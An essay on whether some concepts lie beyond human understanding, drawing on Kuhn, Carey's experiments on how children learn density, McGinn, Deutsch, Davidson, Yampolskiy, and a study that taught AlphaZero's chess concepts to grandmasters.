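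Kuhn eventually settled on a more modest claim. "Incommensurability thus equals untranslatability," Kuhn wrote, and by translation he meant something almost mechanical, in which a manual tells you which string of words to substitute for another without turning a true statement into a false one. People can learn a language without any such manual. *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1982), one of Kuhn's own papers, separates interpreting an old theory, which he thought both possible and essential, from translating it, which he thought was neither. (Melogno (2020) explains that the distinction was partly a reply to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who had objected to the whole idea of untranslatable schemes.)

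Kuhn had been through this himself. As a graduate student in the 1940s he read Aristotle's physics and found passages so absurd that he couldn't believe an intelligent man had written them. Then he realised that the word he was reading as "motion" also covered growth, decay and other kinds of change. The passages began to make sense as he learned to use Aristotle's terms instead of replacing them with modern equivalents.

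### Children who have weight but not density

Historians have to study conceptual change through the writings of a few unusual adults. Childhood offers better evidence, because a child's mind expands and researchers can test children before and after a change.

Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, tested 78 children aged three to nine in Massachusetts. They first checked whether young children confuse size with weight, as the psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder had suggested. The children predicted which cubes would fit in a box and which would collapse a foam bridge. Even the youngest rarely mixed up size and weight. Wang, Williamson and Meltzoff (2018), in *Preschool physics*, later found that four- and five-year-olds did better than chance on three tasks that required them to use weight to make something happen, such as working a balance scale. So children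 of that age have a usable concept of weight.

The results were different when Smith and colleagues tested the children on density. They first showed the children pairs of steel and aluminium pieces of the same size, to teach them that steel is heavier for its size. They then covered ten new blocks in yellow paper and asked each child to sort them, one at a time, into a steel family and an aluminium family. The smallest steel block weighed 72 grams and the largest aluminium block 300 grams, so a child who sorted by weight alone would put both in the wrong family. In another task, the children held one steel and one aluminium block and said which was steel. In a third, they handled uncovered cylinders of wood, aluminium and brass and said whether one was made of "a heavier kind of stuff".

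The overall pattern across the three tasks was as follows:

| Age | Weight only, or no clear pattern | Weight and density mixed | Density separate from weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 17% | 83% | 0% |
| 6–7 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| 8–9 | 0% | 33% | 67% |

Most five-year-olds judged sometimes by how heavy a block was and sometimes by how heavy it was for its size, apparently without noticing that these were different questions. Smith and colleagues conclude that such a child has a single concept that does both jobs, much as Newton's mass did. (Some children also made the opposite mistake and called a small dense cylinder heavier than a large one that outweighed it.)

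Only the eight- and nine-year-olds did better with the uncovered cylinders, where they could see which material was which. Three-quarters of this age group got everything right, against a third when they had to tell covered steel from covered aluminium. If the younger children had understood density but couldn't adjust for size by feel, they should have improved too.

The children's idea of weight was also changing. In interviews with some of them, most of the four- to six-year-olds said that a piece of styrofoam weighed nothing at all, often because it didn't feel as if it weighed anything. Most of the eight- and nine-year-olds said that it weighed a tiny bit, because everything has to weigh something. Their idea of weight had changed from a feeling in the hand to a property of matter. These ideas shifted together over the same few years, as one would expect from Kuhn's account.

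The study is limited because it compared different children at each age instead of following the same children as they grew up. The groups were small, and many of the children came from one private school. The ages also vary, since TERC's *Conceptions of Treatment Students on the Grade 3 Pre-Interview* describes a later group in which a separate concept of density was "almost totally absent" at the start of third grade, when American children are about eight.

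The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning means testing guesses, and that a learner cannot test a guess she has no means of stating. This is MacIntyre's argument about the wheel, applied to learning. If it were sound, nobody could ever learn a really new concept. Carey (2014) lists it among the challenges that her theory of conceptual development has to meet.

Carey's answer, in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), is that a learner can have a symbol before she has the concept. A teacher writes D = W/V on the board, for density equals weight divided by volume. Many children understand only that something equals something else divided by something. The formula is a placeholder, and the children then have to give it a meaning. Carey describes a set of lessons in which they first meet a contradiction, because they say that one grain of rice weighs nothing but can see that fifty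 grains weigh something. Later they work with drawings of boxes that contain equal numbers of dots. The number of boxes stands for volume, the number of dots for weight, and the dots in each box for density. After going back and forth between drawings and real objects enough times, the children can use the formula to explain why two things of the same size weigh different amounts.

### Looking back and looking ahead

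An adult can describe how a five-year-old thinks about steel. The child has one idea of heaviness, which she uses sometimes for total weight and sometimes for weight relative to size. She can't describe the adult's thinking, because she hasn't yet separated those two things. If she has heard the word, she can truthfully say "I'm going to learn about density", and she can even copy out the formula. In the same way, the immunologist might write down a true sentence from her expanded self's notebook tonight without understanding it.

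Translation between the child's concepts and the adult's fails in both directions. Carey argues that the child's single concept is incoherent in adult terms, and that the adult's two concepts can't be expressed in the child's. The adult's advantage is that, by studying enough of the child's answers with some explanation to help, she can construct a way of thinking that would produce them. This is easiest when the later concepts split an earlier one. Sometimes they merge earlier ones instead, and the adult has to bring back a division she stopped making long ago. For example, a young child treats solid objects, liquids and air as quite different kinds of thing, while an adult thinks of them all as matter.

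A mind with newer concepts does not automatically understand older ones, either. Piaget and Inhelder were very able adults, yet they thought children confused size and weight in a way that the later experiments failed to find. Kuhn was a trained physicist when he misread Aristotle. The immunologist's expanded self could misremember her earlier thinking in the same way. The page would give her expanded self a record of that thinking, which is a good reason to write it even if it turns out to be wrong about the future.

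The children also show that people can learn a concept they could not have foreseen. A five-year-old could not have described density, yet most of the children in the sample had the concept by eight or nine. Their brains had grown in the meantime, so they too may have needed a kind of expansion. But growing up is evidently not enough, because Carey reports that a large proportion of secondary-school students never make the change, even though their science lessons aim at it.

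Adults with fully grown brains do it too. Carey's example is the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who suspected that the sun somehow moved the planets and coined the term *vis motrix* for whatever did the moving. With no teacher who already understood the idea, he spent years developing it through comparisons with light and magnetism, and it became an ancestor of Newton's gravity. Nobody in 1700 could have explained how two kilograms of clay might become two and a half, but today first-year physics students work it out as homework. Some concepts may be impossible for any human to learn, a condition philosophers call cognitive closure, but people's failure to foresee a concept is not evidence that they could never learn it.

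## Whether some thoughts are beyond any human mind

In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn defined exactly what it means for a thought to be beyond a mind's reach. He called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if and only if none of its ways of forming concepts could lead it to grasp the property or understand the theory.

The definition applies to whole types of mind, so someone who dropped chemistry at fourteen isn't closed to it. A property can also be real even if some minds are closed to it. McGinn's example is the electron, which monkeys presumably can't conceive of. He calls closure relative when some kinds of mind can solve a problem that others can't, and absolute when no possible mind could solve it. Armadillos, for example, are relatively closed to elementary arithmetic, since people can do it. Only relative closure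 could put a problem beyond the immunologist but within reach of her expanded self, because neither could solve an absolutely closed problem.

### A question people can ask but perhaps not answer

A closed mind may still notice that something needs explaining. McGinn imagines a mind like the one the philosopher David Hume described, in which every idea is a copy of something it has sensed. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom, so it could be puzzled by melting ice without ever being able to explain it.

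McGinn thinks people are in this position about consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain produces it, and asks how a person could form a concept of that property. Introspection makes her aware of the pain in her knee but doesn't show her how the pain depends on her brain. If she looks at the brain, she finds tissue laid out in space, and McGinn can't imagine any arrangement of things in space that would make it clear why the brain's owner is in pain. She could also try to infer the property from what she sees. But people got the concept of a molecule, he suggests, by thinking of ordinary objects on a much smaller scale, and smaller pieces of brain would be no more help than large ones. A freer kind of inference would add only what she needed to explain her physical observations, and consciousness isn't one of those observations.

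The last step is the weakest. A surgeon can stimulate a patient's brain and record both the stimulation and what she says she feels, so the data do include consciousness, through patients' reports. Nobody knows whether such data could suggest the missing concept, but McGinn's argument about studying the brain alone doesn't rule it out. Claims about permanent limits also call for caution because the philosopher John Locke thought the true science of matter was for ever beyond people, and McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong.

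The argument is mostly about what people could discover on their own, but the immunologist's colleagues might have a teacher. McGinn considers a similar case, in which God offers people the missing concept. He thinks this is impossible, but he doubts that people who had the concept would still find the link mysterious. If a superior mind could teach humans a concept, then humans were never closed to it, even if they had no hope of finding it themselves.

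McGinn adds in a footnote that more general intelligence would not remove a limit of this kind. However large our descendants' frontal lobes became, they would still be stumped by consciousness as long as they formed their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. So if the immunologist's expanded self were merely faster, with a bigger memory, it would keep every closure she has now. She would need a new way of forming concepts. The only candidate McGinn can just about make sense of is a mind that thinks about brains and consciousness as people think about numbers, without relying on the senses or introspection.

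Some limits on what a mind can grasp have little to do with intelligence. According to McGinn, a man born blind can't grasp the concept of seeing red, and people can't conceive of what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes. New sense organs might let a person understand both experiences without making her more intelligent.

### Why a limit seems likely

Any mind that learns needs some structure to begin with. Jerry Fodor, who doubted that anyone could learn a really new concept, argued that a mind's innate structure must also restrict the concepts it can acquire. He called a mind epistemically bounded if it has significant limits on the beliefs it can entertain. Human thought might even be one of the things that human thinkers can't understand. *Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) divides the mind into specialised, largely innate systems, called modules, and a remainder that includes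 thinking and deciding what to believe. Fodor judged that psychology had made almost no progress on the remainder, and he suspected, though he did not prove, that people might have a serious hope of understanding only the modules.

We can easily accept that a mind's structure limits what it can think, but it is much harder to say how large those limits are. People also borrow concepts they couldn't have formed alone. A patient can have beliefs about her own T cells because she trusts her immunologist, who trusts a machine that counts them. Neither woman needs an innate ability to recognise T cells.

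The physicist David Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, gives reasons for thinking the limits on human thought are severe. Brains use a great deal of energy for their weight, so natural selection should have given people roughly the minimum mental ability they needed to live as social omnivores in African forest and savanna. If a complete science requires an ability that was useless there and didn't arise as a side effect of a useful one, people probably lack it.

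This is a fair reason to expect gaps. But the same reasoning would have led an observer 50,000 years ago to doubt that humans would ever develop particle physics, which also had no use on the savanna. Wolpert acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that tools and culture extended people's minds, which in turn helped them make better tools.

He also has a statistical argument. Take every other species that has ever lived, billions of them, and ask whether it had all the abilities needed to understand physical reality. The answer is no each time, since every one of them would fail to understand things that humans already know. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such runs. After n cases that all came out the same way, the probability that the next will do so too is

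(n + 1) / (n + 2)

With n at a billion, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion. But the rule treats humans as one more sample from the same population as every other species. No other species has ever done long division, so the rule gives the same odds against humans doing it, yet children do it routinely. The failures of species without written symbols are poor evidence about what a species with them can do.

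### Mathematics in the shape of speech

Wolpert's most original argument is about the form of mathematics. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite set ("1 + 1 = 2" is a string of five), and every proof is a finite sequence of such statements. Human conversation, which people developed for purposes such as boasting around a fire after a hunt, has the same form. Either the deepest structure of reality happens to fit a tool that people made for talking to one another, or people notice only the parts of reality that fit. An ant that could describe the world only in scent trails might likewise conclude that it happened to have the right tool for describing it.

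Wolpert's most extreme example is the paramecium, a single-celled pond organism. It doesn't know the answers to questions about physics, and it can't even conceive of a question. He wonders whether understanding reality requires something equally basic that people can't conceive of. This goes further than the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's remark that the universe may be queerer than we can suppose. As Wolpert points out, Haldane expected people one day to look at existence from the point of view of non-human minds, so he seems to have meant things people haven't yet conceived of rather than things they could never grasp.

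The worry about strings is partly right, because any notation made of finite strings provably leaves almost all numbers with endless decimal expansions without a name. Anyone can put all the finite strings of an alphabet into a single list, shortest first and then in alphabetical order, but Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list can contain all of these numbers. Cantor's proof is itself written in finite strings, however. An expanded mind that wrote in finite strings would also have the same gap in its notation, so this limit doesn't separate human minds from more intelligent ones that write the same way.

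Wolpert asks what mathematics would be like if proofs could be infinitely long, or if their steps were continuous, like the points on a curve. He notes that logicians already study systems with infinitely long sentences. Nobody can write out such a sentence, but people can define one briefly. For the same reason, Wolpert sets aside the famous impossibility theorems of mathematics. Alan Turing, for example, proved that no computer program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. People can still say precisely what such a program would do, so they can understand the answers it would give, even though some will never be known.

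The remaining argument is only that something might exist that no string of symbols could convey. Wolpert admits that his essay is a string of symbols, and that by its own reasoning it may leave out something that would overturn it. He replies that mathematicians keep working although they can't prove that their whole system is free of contradiction. That is a good defence against being refuted by a mere possibility, but it doesn't show how likely the possibility is. The striking fit between mathematics and speech doesn't show this either, because it would look the same to people whether they were missing nothing or nearly everything.

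### Using a theory that nobody can picture

People often say that they can't understand something when they mean that they can't picture it. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, think McGinn confuses the two. They call a mind representationally closed to a property if it could never produce a true theory of it, and psychologically closed to a theory if it could never grasp it intuitively. A false theory can make perfect sense, as Ptolemy's astronomy did for centuries, and a theory that is true, as far as anyone can tell, can make no intuitive sense. Their example of the latter is superposition in quantum mechanics, which they describe as a particle being in two places at the same time. A physicist may never be able to imagine that, but she can use Schrödinger's equation to predict what particles will do.

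Vlerick and Boudry's objection is effective against one step of McGinn's argument. He asks readers to think of a visible feature of the brain that would remove the feeling of mystery about consciousness, and when they fail, he concludes that no such feature could explain it. But feelings of mystery have been a poor guide to what people can understand. As Vlerick and Boudry observe, McGinn himself accepts that people have access to modern physics, which can also feel mysterious. Their objection is less convincing against his claim that inference from observations of the brain would never lead to the right concept, because that claim doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. They also acknowledge that they haven't shown that the human mind can grasp everything.

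How useful their distinction is depends on what counts as representing something. A child who copies D = W/V from the board has written a true formula for density but is no closer to having the concept. The physicist can apply her equation to an unfamiliar experiment and notice when a student has gone wrong. That ability seems the right test of whether a person has a concept, and it requires more than having the right symbols but less than a mental picture. By this test, humans can grasp the concept of a 200-dimensional hypersphere. The immunologist could pass it for many concepts she could never visualise, though her expanded self might find them as obvious as a chair.

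### Dogs, chimpanzees and universal machines

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no concepts are closed to people, because people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that any mind could explain. He draws on Turing's 1936 discovery that a single simple machine, given enough time and memory, can carry out any step-by-step calculation that any other such machine can. Turing modelled the machine on a human clerk with pencil and paper, so a human clerk can do this too. In Deutsch's view, a superior mind could therefore surpass a human one only in speed and memory, and people can build themselves more of both. He adds that an inexplicable part of the world would affect the parts that people can explain and spoil their explanations, so he considers belief in it no better than belief in the supernatural.

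The example of a dog suggests that the second argument is too strong. No dog understands interest rates, though they may determine whether it has to move house next year. Its expectations about dinner and the postman are still right on most days. A mind can manage quite well in a world whose deeper causes it cannot understand, and have no sign that anything is missing.

The first argument leaves a gap between calculating and understanding. A laptop is also a universal computer, if somebody keeps adding memory, but it doesn't understand everything. Deutsch is aware of this, and thinks people have a further ability to create new explanations, which nobody yet knows how to program. But the proof that clerks and laptops can calculate anything calculable doesn't show that this further ability is universal too. He may be right that it is, but the evidence is mostly that people have explained a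 great deal, including many things that once seemed impossible to explain.

The opposing argument compares people with animals. A review of Thomas Nagel's book *The View from Nowhere* in The New York Review of Books says that a dog can't understand calculus, and that perhaps people can't grasp the concepts of some more advanced physics. Bostrom's remark about chimpanzees and human philosophy is a similar comparison. These comparisons show that one kind of mind can be closed to ideas that another can grasp (relative closure), and that a creature may not suspect it is closed to them. Applying this to people requires assuming that a superior mind would differ from a human mind as a human mind differs from a dog's.

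Language is the obvious reason to doubt that some thoughts are beyond any human mind, because it lets a person refer to something she doesn't understand. The immunologist can write down "the concept my expanded self will find most useful", wonder about it, and later ask her expanded self to explain it. Dogs, by contrast, don't wonder what a mortgage is. People can also learn a word or formula before they understand it and work out its meaning later, as Carey's pupils did with the formula for density.

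Writing removes another limit, which is that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. Most people would get lost multiplying 48,317 by 9,264 in their heads, but a ten-year-old can do it on paper. *On Fodor's Problem* draws the same contrast between private thought, which lasts seconds or minutes and often has no outside support, and science, which we have no reason to think one unaided person could do. So a fair comparison with a lone chimpanzee's brain would count the library and the laboratory along with the human brain.

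People can follow any written procedure, which lets them carry out reasoning they could never have invented, but they won't necessarily understand it. A clerk who spent 70,000 years working through one of Deep Blue's moves on paper would end up with the right move but might still not know why it was good.

Wolpert accepts that tools have enormously increased what people can do, but he suspects that they have only strengthened existing abilities without adding a new kind of thought. The clerk supports his view somewhat, because paper gave her more memory and a rule to follow, but the understanding still had to come from somewhere else. However, nobody has said what would count as a wholly new kind of thought, and a Stone Age hunter might reasonably have taken an algebraic proof for one.

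Computer science has a model for each side. Suppose a machine must check whether the brackets in a line of symbols are properly paired. If it has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, it will fail on some long lines because it has too few states to keep track of all the open brackets. With an unlimited tape to write on, it can handle lines of any length. It can even become a universal machine, and adding a second tape or a bigger alphabet won't let it compute anything new. Wolpert describes a series of more powerful machines, each with an "oracle" that instantly answers questions the previous machine can never settle. Mathematicians can define an endless series of them, but nobody has built even the first or knows how to.

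Some abilities form a hierarchy in which each level is out of reach from the one below. There are also thresholds beyond which every machine can do the same things, though at different speeds. If understanding is a hierarchy, people are probably somewhere in the middle. If it has a threshold, language and writing seem like good candidates for the point where our species crossed it. Comparing people with other animals can't show which is true, because all the other animals are below the proposed threshold.

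### A language that nobody could translate

If Donald Davidson's objection to untranslatable conceptual schemes worked, it would end this discussion. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) treats two people as sharing a conceptual scheme if each can translate what the other says. A completely alien scheme would then be a language whose sentences were mostly true but which nobody could translate into ours. He thinks this description makes no clear sense.

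Davidson's reason comes from the logician Alfred Tarski's work on truth. The sentence "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. A theory that gave such a statement for every English sentence would settle which English sentences are true. A similar theory for German, written in English, would have to include the statement that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and writing that statement requires translating the German sentence. Davidson concludes that people have no understanding of truth, as applied to a language, that doesn't rely on translation. So if the alien sentences can't be translated, people don't know what they mean by calling them true.

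Davidson then turns to languages that translate only in part. Suppose a friend sees a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands.) If he has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably decide that he uses "yawl" in an unusual way, because otherwise he has made a silly mistake about what is in front of him. Davidson thinks all interpretation works like this. You can't find out what someone means without assuming that most of his beliefs are true, and you can identify disagreements only against that background. The evidence doesn't settle whether a remaining difference lies in his beliefs or in his concepts.

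Davidson considers a case similar to the immunologist's. People might be able to translate the language of Saturn, and Saturnians might be able to translate the language of Pluto, even though people could not translate Plutonian. Monthly versions of the immunologist could form the same kind of chain. Each could explain herself to the version before, but after enough months the latest might be saying things that the first could never follow. Davidson responds by asking how anyone would know that the Saturnian was translating, since people might have mistranslated the Saturnian.

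Davidson's answer is more convincing about aliens than about a colleague. Suppose the hundredth version of the immunologist leaves a page of marks that only the ninety-ninth version can read. The ninety-ninth version reads it, and the patient in bed four recovers. After this has happened thirty times, the hospital staff have excellent evidence that the marks mean something. Davidson could reply that the staff have also begun to translate, since they now know that some of the marks concern the patient in bed four. That seems right, and it makes a total failure of translation hard to imagine. But a concept could be beyond the staff even if translation failed only in part. The hundredth version could share nearly all her beliefs with them and still have one concept that none of them could ever learn.

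*Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) reports a different reply from Nagel, who points to people who have the mental age of a nine-year-old all their lives. Others understand truths that these people can't, and there could be beings who likewise understand things that the rest of us never could. This makes Davidson's argument look weak. If everyone on earth had stopped developing mentally at nine, one of them could have used it to conclude that no truth lay beyond their language, but general relativity would still have been true.

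Edward thinks that this explains why it is natural to believe in ungraspable truths, but doesn't answer Davidson's reason for rejecting that belief, since Nagel doesn't discuss the appeal to Tarski. Edward's own answer is to distinguish having the concepts used in a thought from being able to follow it. Suppose a child who knows how to play chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players tell her that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves and show her on the board, but she can't follow it. Further tests show that she will never follow a case this complicated, though she manages easier ones. Yet she has all the concepts the explanation uses, such as king, move and checkmate. Davidson could therefore hold that every truth can be translated into our language, and still agree that we couldn't follow some of the translations.

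The child's problem differs from the monkey's. Fodor's bounded minds lack a concept they need to state a hypothesis. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) adds syntactic, abductive and implementational limits, to use the abstract's terms. A mind may have all the right concepts but be unable to combine them in the right way, think of the right hypothesis, or carry out the reasoning with the brain it has. The paper also distinguishes an individual's limits from a society's, which matters when an argument is too long for one person.

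### In principle and in a lifetime

Deutsch's claim concerns what people could understand with unlimited time and memory, and nobody has either. Suppose a reader checks one line of reasoning every ten seconds, ten hours a day, for fifty years without a holiday. That makes 360 lines an hour and 3,600 a day, so she gets through

3,600 × 365 × 50 = 65,700,000

lines, or about 66 million. With 40 lines to a page and 400 pages to a book, her life's work comes to some 4,100 books. An argument of a billion lines would take more than fifteen such lives. It would contain no concept that she couldn't learn and no step that she couldn't check, and she would die before the end of the first tenth. A mind that worked a million times faster would finish her fifty years of checking in about 11 minutes.

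A team can divide up the lines of a very long argument, and a computer can check them, as computers already do for some very long proofs. This establishes whether the argument is correct, but even a reader who lived long enough to finish it might still not understand it, just as someone can follow spoken directions correctly across a strange city and arrive with no idea of where they have been. To understand a long argument, a reader needs a few ideas from which she could work out roughly how the rest must go.

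New concepts sometimes supply those ideas, and they can greatly shorten an argument. Writing the number one million in tally marks, at one mark a second, takes nearly a month of ten-hour days. Writing it in decimal takes seven digits and about three seconds, and a child can learn the system in a year or two. The expanded immunologist might likewise have concepts that reduce the billion lines to a page. Her colleagues could follow that page if she could teach them the concepts, but otherwise they would have to work from the billion lines. In practice, a sign of an ungraspable concept might be an explanation that is short for her but that nobody can shorten for anyone else.

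Shortening also has a limit that applies to every mind. There are eight strings of three binary digits and only seven shorter ones, counting the empty string, so no code can give each of the eight a shorter name of its own. The same is true at any length. Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, uses this fact to argue that advanced AI systems will make decisions nobody can explain. He reasons that a decision follows from the data and the system that made it, that a useful explanation has to be simpler than both, and that some strings of data can't be compressed without loss.

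He makes two separate claims, that AI is unexplainable and that it is incomprehensible. He calls an AI unexplainable if nobody can explain certain of its decisions in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He calls it incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation of certain decisions. His example is a lender's program that weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. It could report all hundred with their weights, but the applicant would learn very little. Or it could list only the two that mattered most, but that would leave out 98 others that also affected the decision and might have changed it.

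The counting argument proves that some strings are incompressible, but not that a particular machine's decisions resemble them. Decisions about an orderly world may well have some order in them. "Completely accurate" is also a strict standard for an explanation. People can understand how the moon's pull causes tides without knowing the shape of the sea bed, which affects the height of the tide in every harbour.

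Yampolskiy supports the claim about comprehension mainly with comparisons, several of them without further evidence. Adults tell small children that the stork brings babies, and he expects a superintelligence to be at least as far beyond adults as adults are beyond those children. This repeats the animal comparison with a child in place of the dog, but most children later learn the truth. He notes that American students planning graduate study in mathematical sciences average 163 on a test of quantitative reasoning, compared with 148 for those planning to study history. That difference may reflect the students' interests and practice, and it doesn't show that the history students couldn't learn the mathematics. He also suggests that no human could understand a concept that required an IQ of 250. But an IQ score ranks a person against other people. With an average of 100 and a standard deviation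 of 15, about one person in 10²³ would score 250, so nobody could find out which concepts required it.

His comparison with computers has the same weakness, as he acknowledges. He likens people to simple machines, which can't recognise patterns that more powerful machines can. But he grants that people and superintelligent machines would belong to the same class if they had infinite time, and that the machines' memory would only seem infinite to us. People would therefore face a serious limit of size, as the reader does with her 66 million lines.

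The last comparison is with Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof within a given system. Yampolskiy matches an AI's decisions to mathematical statements and their explanations to proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the matching needn't preserve what the decisions are about. Gödel's theorem would also limit a superintelligence that reasoned within such a system just as it limits people, so it can't show that a superintelligence understands what people never could. And a program reaches a decision in a finite number of steps, which it could print out. The printout might be far too long for anyone to read, but it would exist, unlike the proof that Gödel's theorem rules out.

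## What superhuman machines show about unfamiliar concepts

Chess allows a more direct test than comparing people with dogs. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, plays better than any human, and its makers can read every number inside it. If it uses concepts that no chess player has, they can try to extract one and teach it to a person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four of the world's best players in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

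AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, without a teacher or records of human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves. Schut and colleagues searched the program for concepts that people don't have.

### Getting a concept out of the network

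The network represents each chess position as a list of numbers in each of its layers. In layer 19, one of the two that Schut and colleagues searched, the list has 16,384 entries. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction among these numbers, which can be written as another list, v. Multiplying each entry of v by the matching entry in the position's list, z, and adding the results gives v · z, which measures how strongly the position shows the concept.

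The difficulty is to find v without knowing in advance what the concept is. Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations and settles on one. Suppose it settles on a slow regrouping of its pieces and rejects an immediate attack. Something about the regrouping presumably made it better, so the method looks for a v on which the chosen line scores at least as high as the rejected one after every move:

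v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list for the position t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the list for the position t moves into the rejected line. If the plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The method compares the chosen line with several rejected ones and pushes most entries of v to zero, so that v contains as little as possible besides the concept.

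To decide which layers to search, the team passed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions each set occupied. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games occupied 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The same count on the raw board positions was 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for the humans, so the difference arose inside the network. The count is a rough guide to where unfamiliar ideas might be, because an independent direction needn't correspond to any useful idea.

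The team also wanted concepts that AlphaZero had learned late. To find them, they used positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. Under Elo's formula, that gap gives the stronger version an expected score of about 0.61 per game.

This produced a large number of candidates, many of them useless. Some applied to only one position, and others were already familiar to players. The first filter was teachability, meaning that one network could pass the concept to another. The team chose as the pupil an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the finished program's move in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same pupil on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples they report, the pupil improved much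 more when trained on the concept's own positions, and a short period of this training brought it to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter tested for novelty. The team tried to rebuild each remaining v from directions found in human games, and then from the same number of directions found in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. Out of every thousand candidates, about 24 survived the first filter and 17 or 18 survived both.

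### Four world champions go back to school

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four surviving concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

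| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster played the natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, where a black pawn can attack it by advancing to h6, and then retreats it to e3. This apparent waste of time draws the pawn forward, which weakens the black king's defences. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. On the concept this puzzle illustrates, the grandmaster improved from none out of four to two out of four.

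Schut and colleagues describe no control group, which is a serious gap because the players may have learned something more general from their lesson, such as to look for strange quiet moves after seeing a dozen of them from AlphaZero. They acknowledge this and reply that players at this level routinely look for unobvious ideas. That is plausible, but the researchers could have tested it by showing some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, as they did with the machine pupil.

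The numbers are also small. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives this average a standard error (how far chance alone would typically move it) of 0.12. That looks too low, because eight rises, three ties and two falls with that average would, by the usual calculation, have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is then less than three standard errors from zero, which is decent evidence of learning but far from conclusive.

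If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them in the opposite order from Carey's pupils, who had a formula for density before they understood it. The grandmasters could apply an idea to new positions, but the idea still has no name. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as using tactical threats for long-term and defensive ends, but they warn that this description may miss much of it. They also admit that it may not be obvious what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. The immunologist's colleagues might learn from her in a similar way, by working through a few dozen of her cases and getting better at the next one, even if she never managed to tell them what to look for.

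The parts of the idea were familiar, too. Chess players have always provoked weaknesses and occasionally sacrificed queens. They were surprised by the combination and by the kind of position in which it worked. So the study shows, at most, that people can learn some concepts that no human had thought of, and these weren't very far from concepts they already had.

The study can't show that humans could grasp all of AlphaZero's concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, described the program's extra knowledge as "not beyond human grasp". But before showing the grandmasters any puzzles, the team discarded every concept that one network couldn't readily teach another, so the concepts tested had already been selected for being teachable. Most of the discarded candidates were probably junk, though nobody checked whether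 a person could learn any of them. The method would also miss any concept that the network stores as something more complicated than a single direction. The five concepts on which no player improved aren't evidence of a permanent limit either, since the players had only a few puzzles and a fixed amount of time for each.

### The "no alien concepts" conjecture

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain step by step how a neural network's internal activity causes what it does. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that this work depends on the "no alien concepts" conjecture, which is that generally intelligent neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. They call a concept alien if a machine uses it in its computation and humans cannot grasp it, however good the explanation.

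Ayonrinde and Jaburi restate the conjecture as a claim about human understanding, which they call explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of any intelligence within a certain "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms apply to people who have plenty of time, concise explanations and tools to extend their memory. The idea is close to Deutsch's view that people are universal explainers, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge his influence.

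They argue that interpretability depends on at least the weak form of the conjecture, and that a great deal follows if it holds, since people could then learn whatever machines learn. Neither point is evidence that the conjecture is true, and they acknowledge that they offer no argument that it is. They also leave the complexity class for others to define. Until somebody does, the strong form is hard to refute, because whenever people failed to understand a machine, a defender could say that it belonged to a higher class.

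The word "most" is a problem for the weak form. A commentator who can explain 39 of AlphaZero's 40 moves has explained most of its play, but the unexplained move may be the one that won the game. If a superior mind's advantage lies in a few unusual ideas, we could understand most of its behaviour and still miss what makes it superior.

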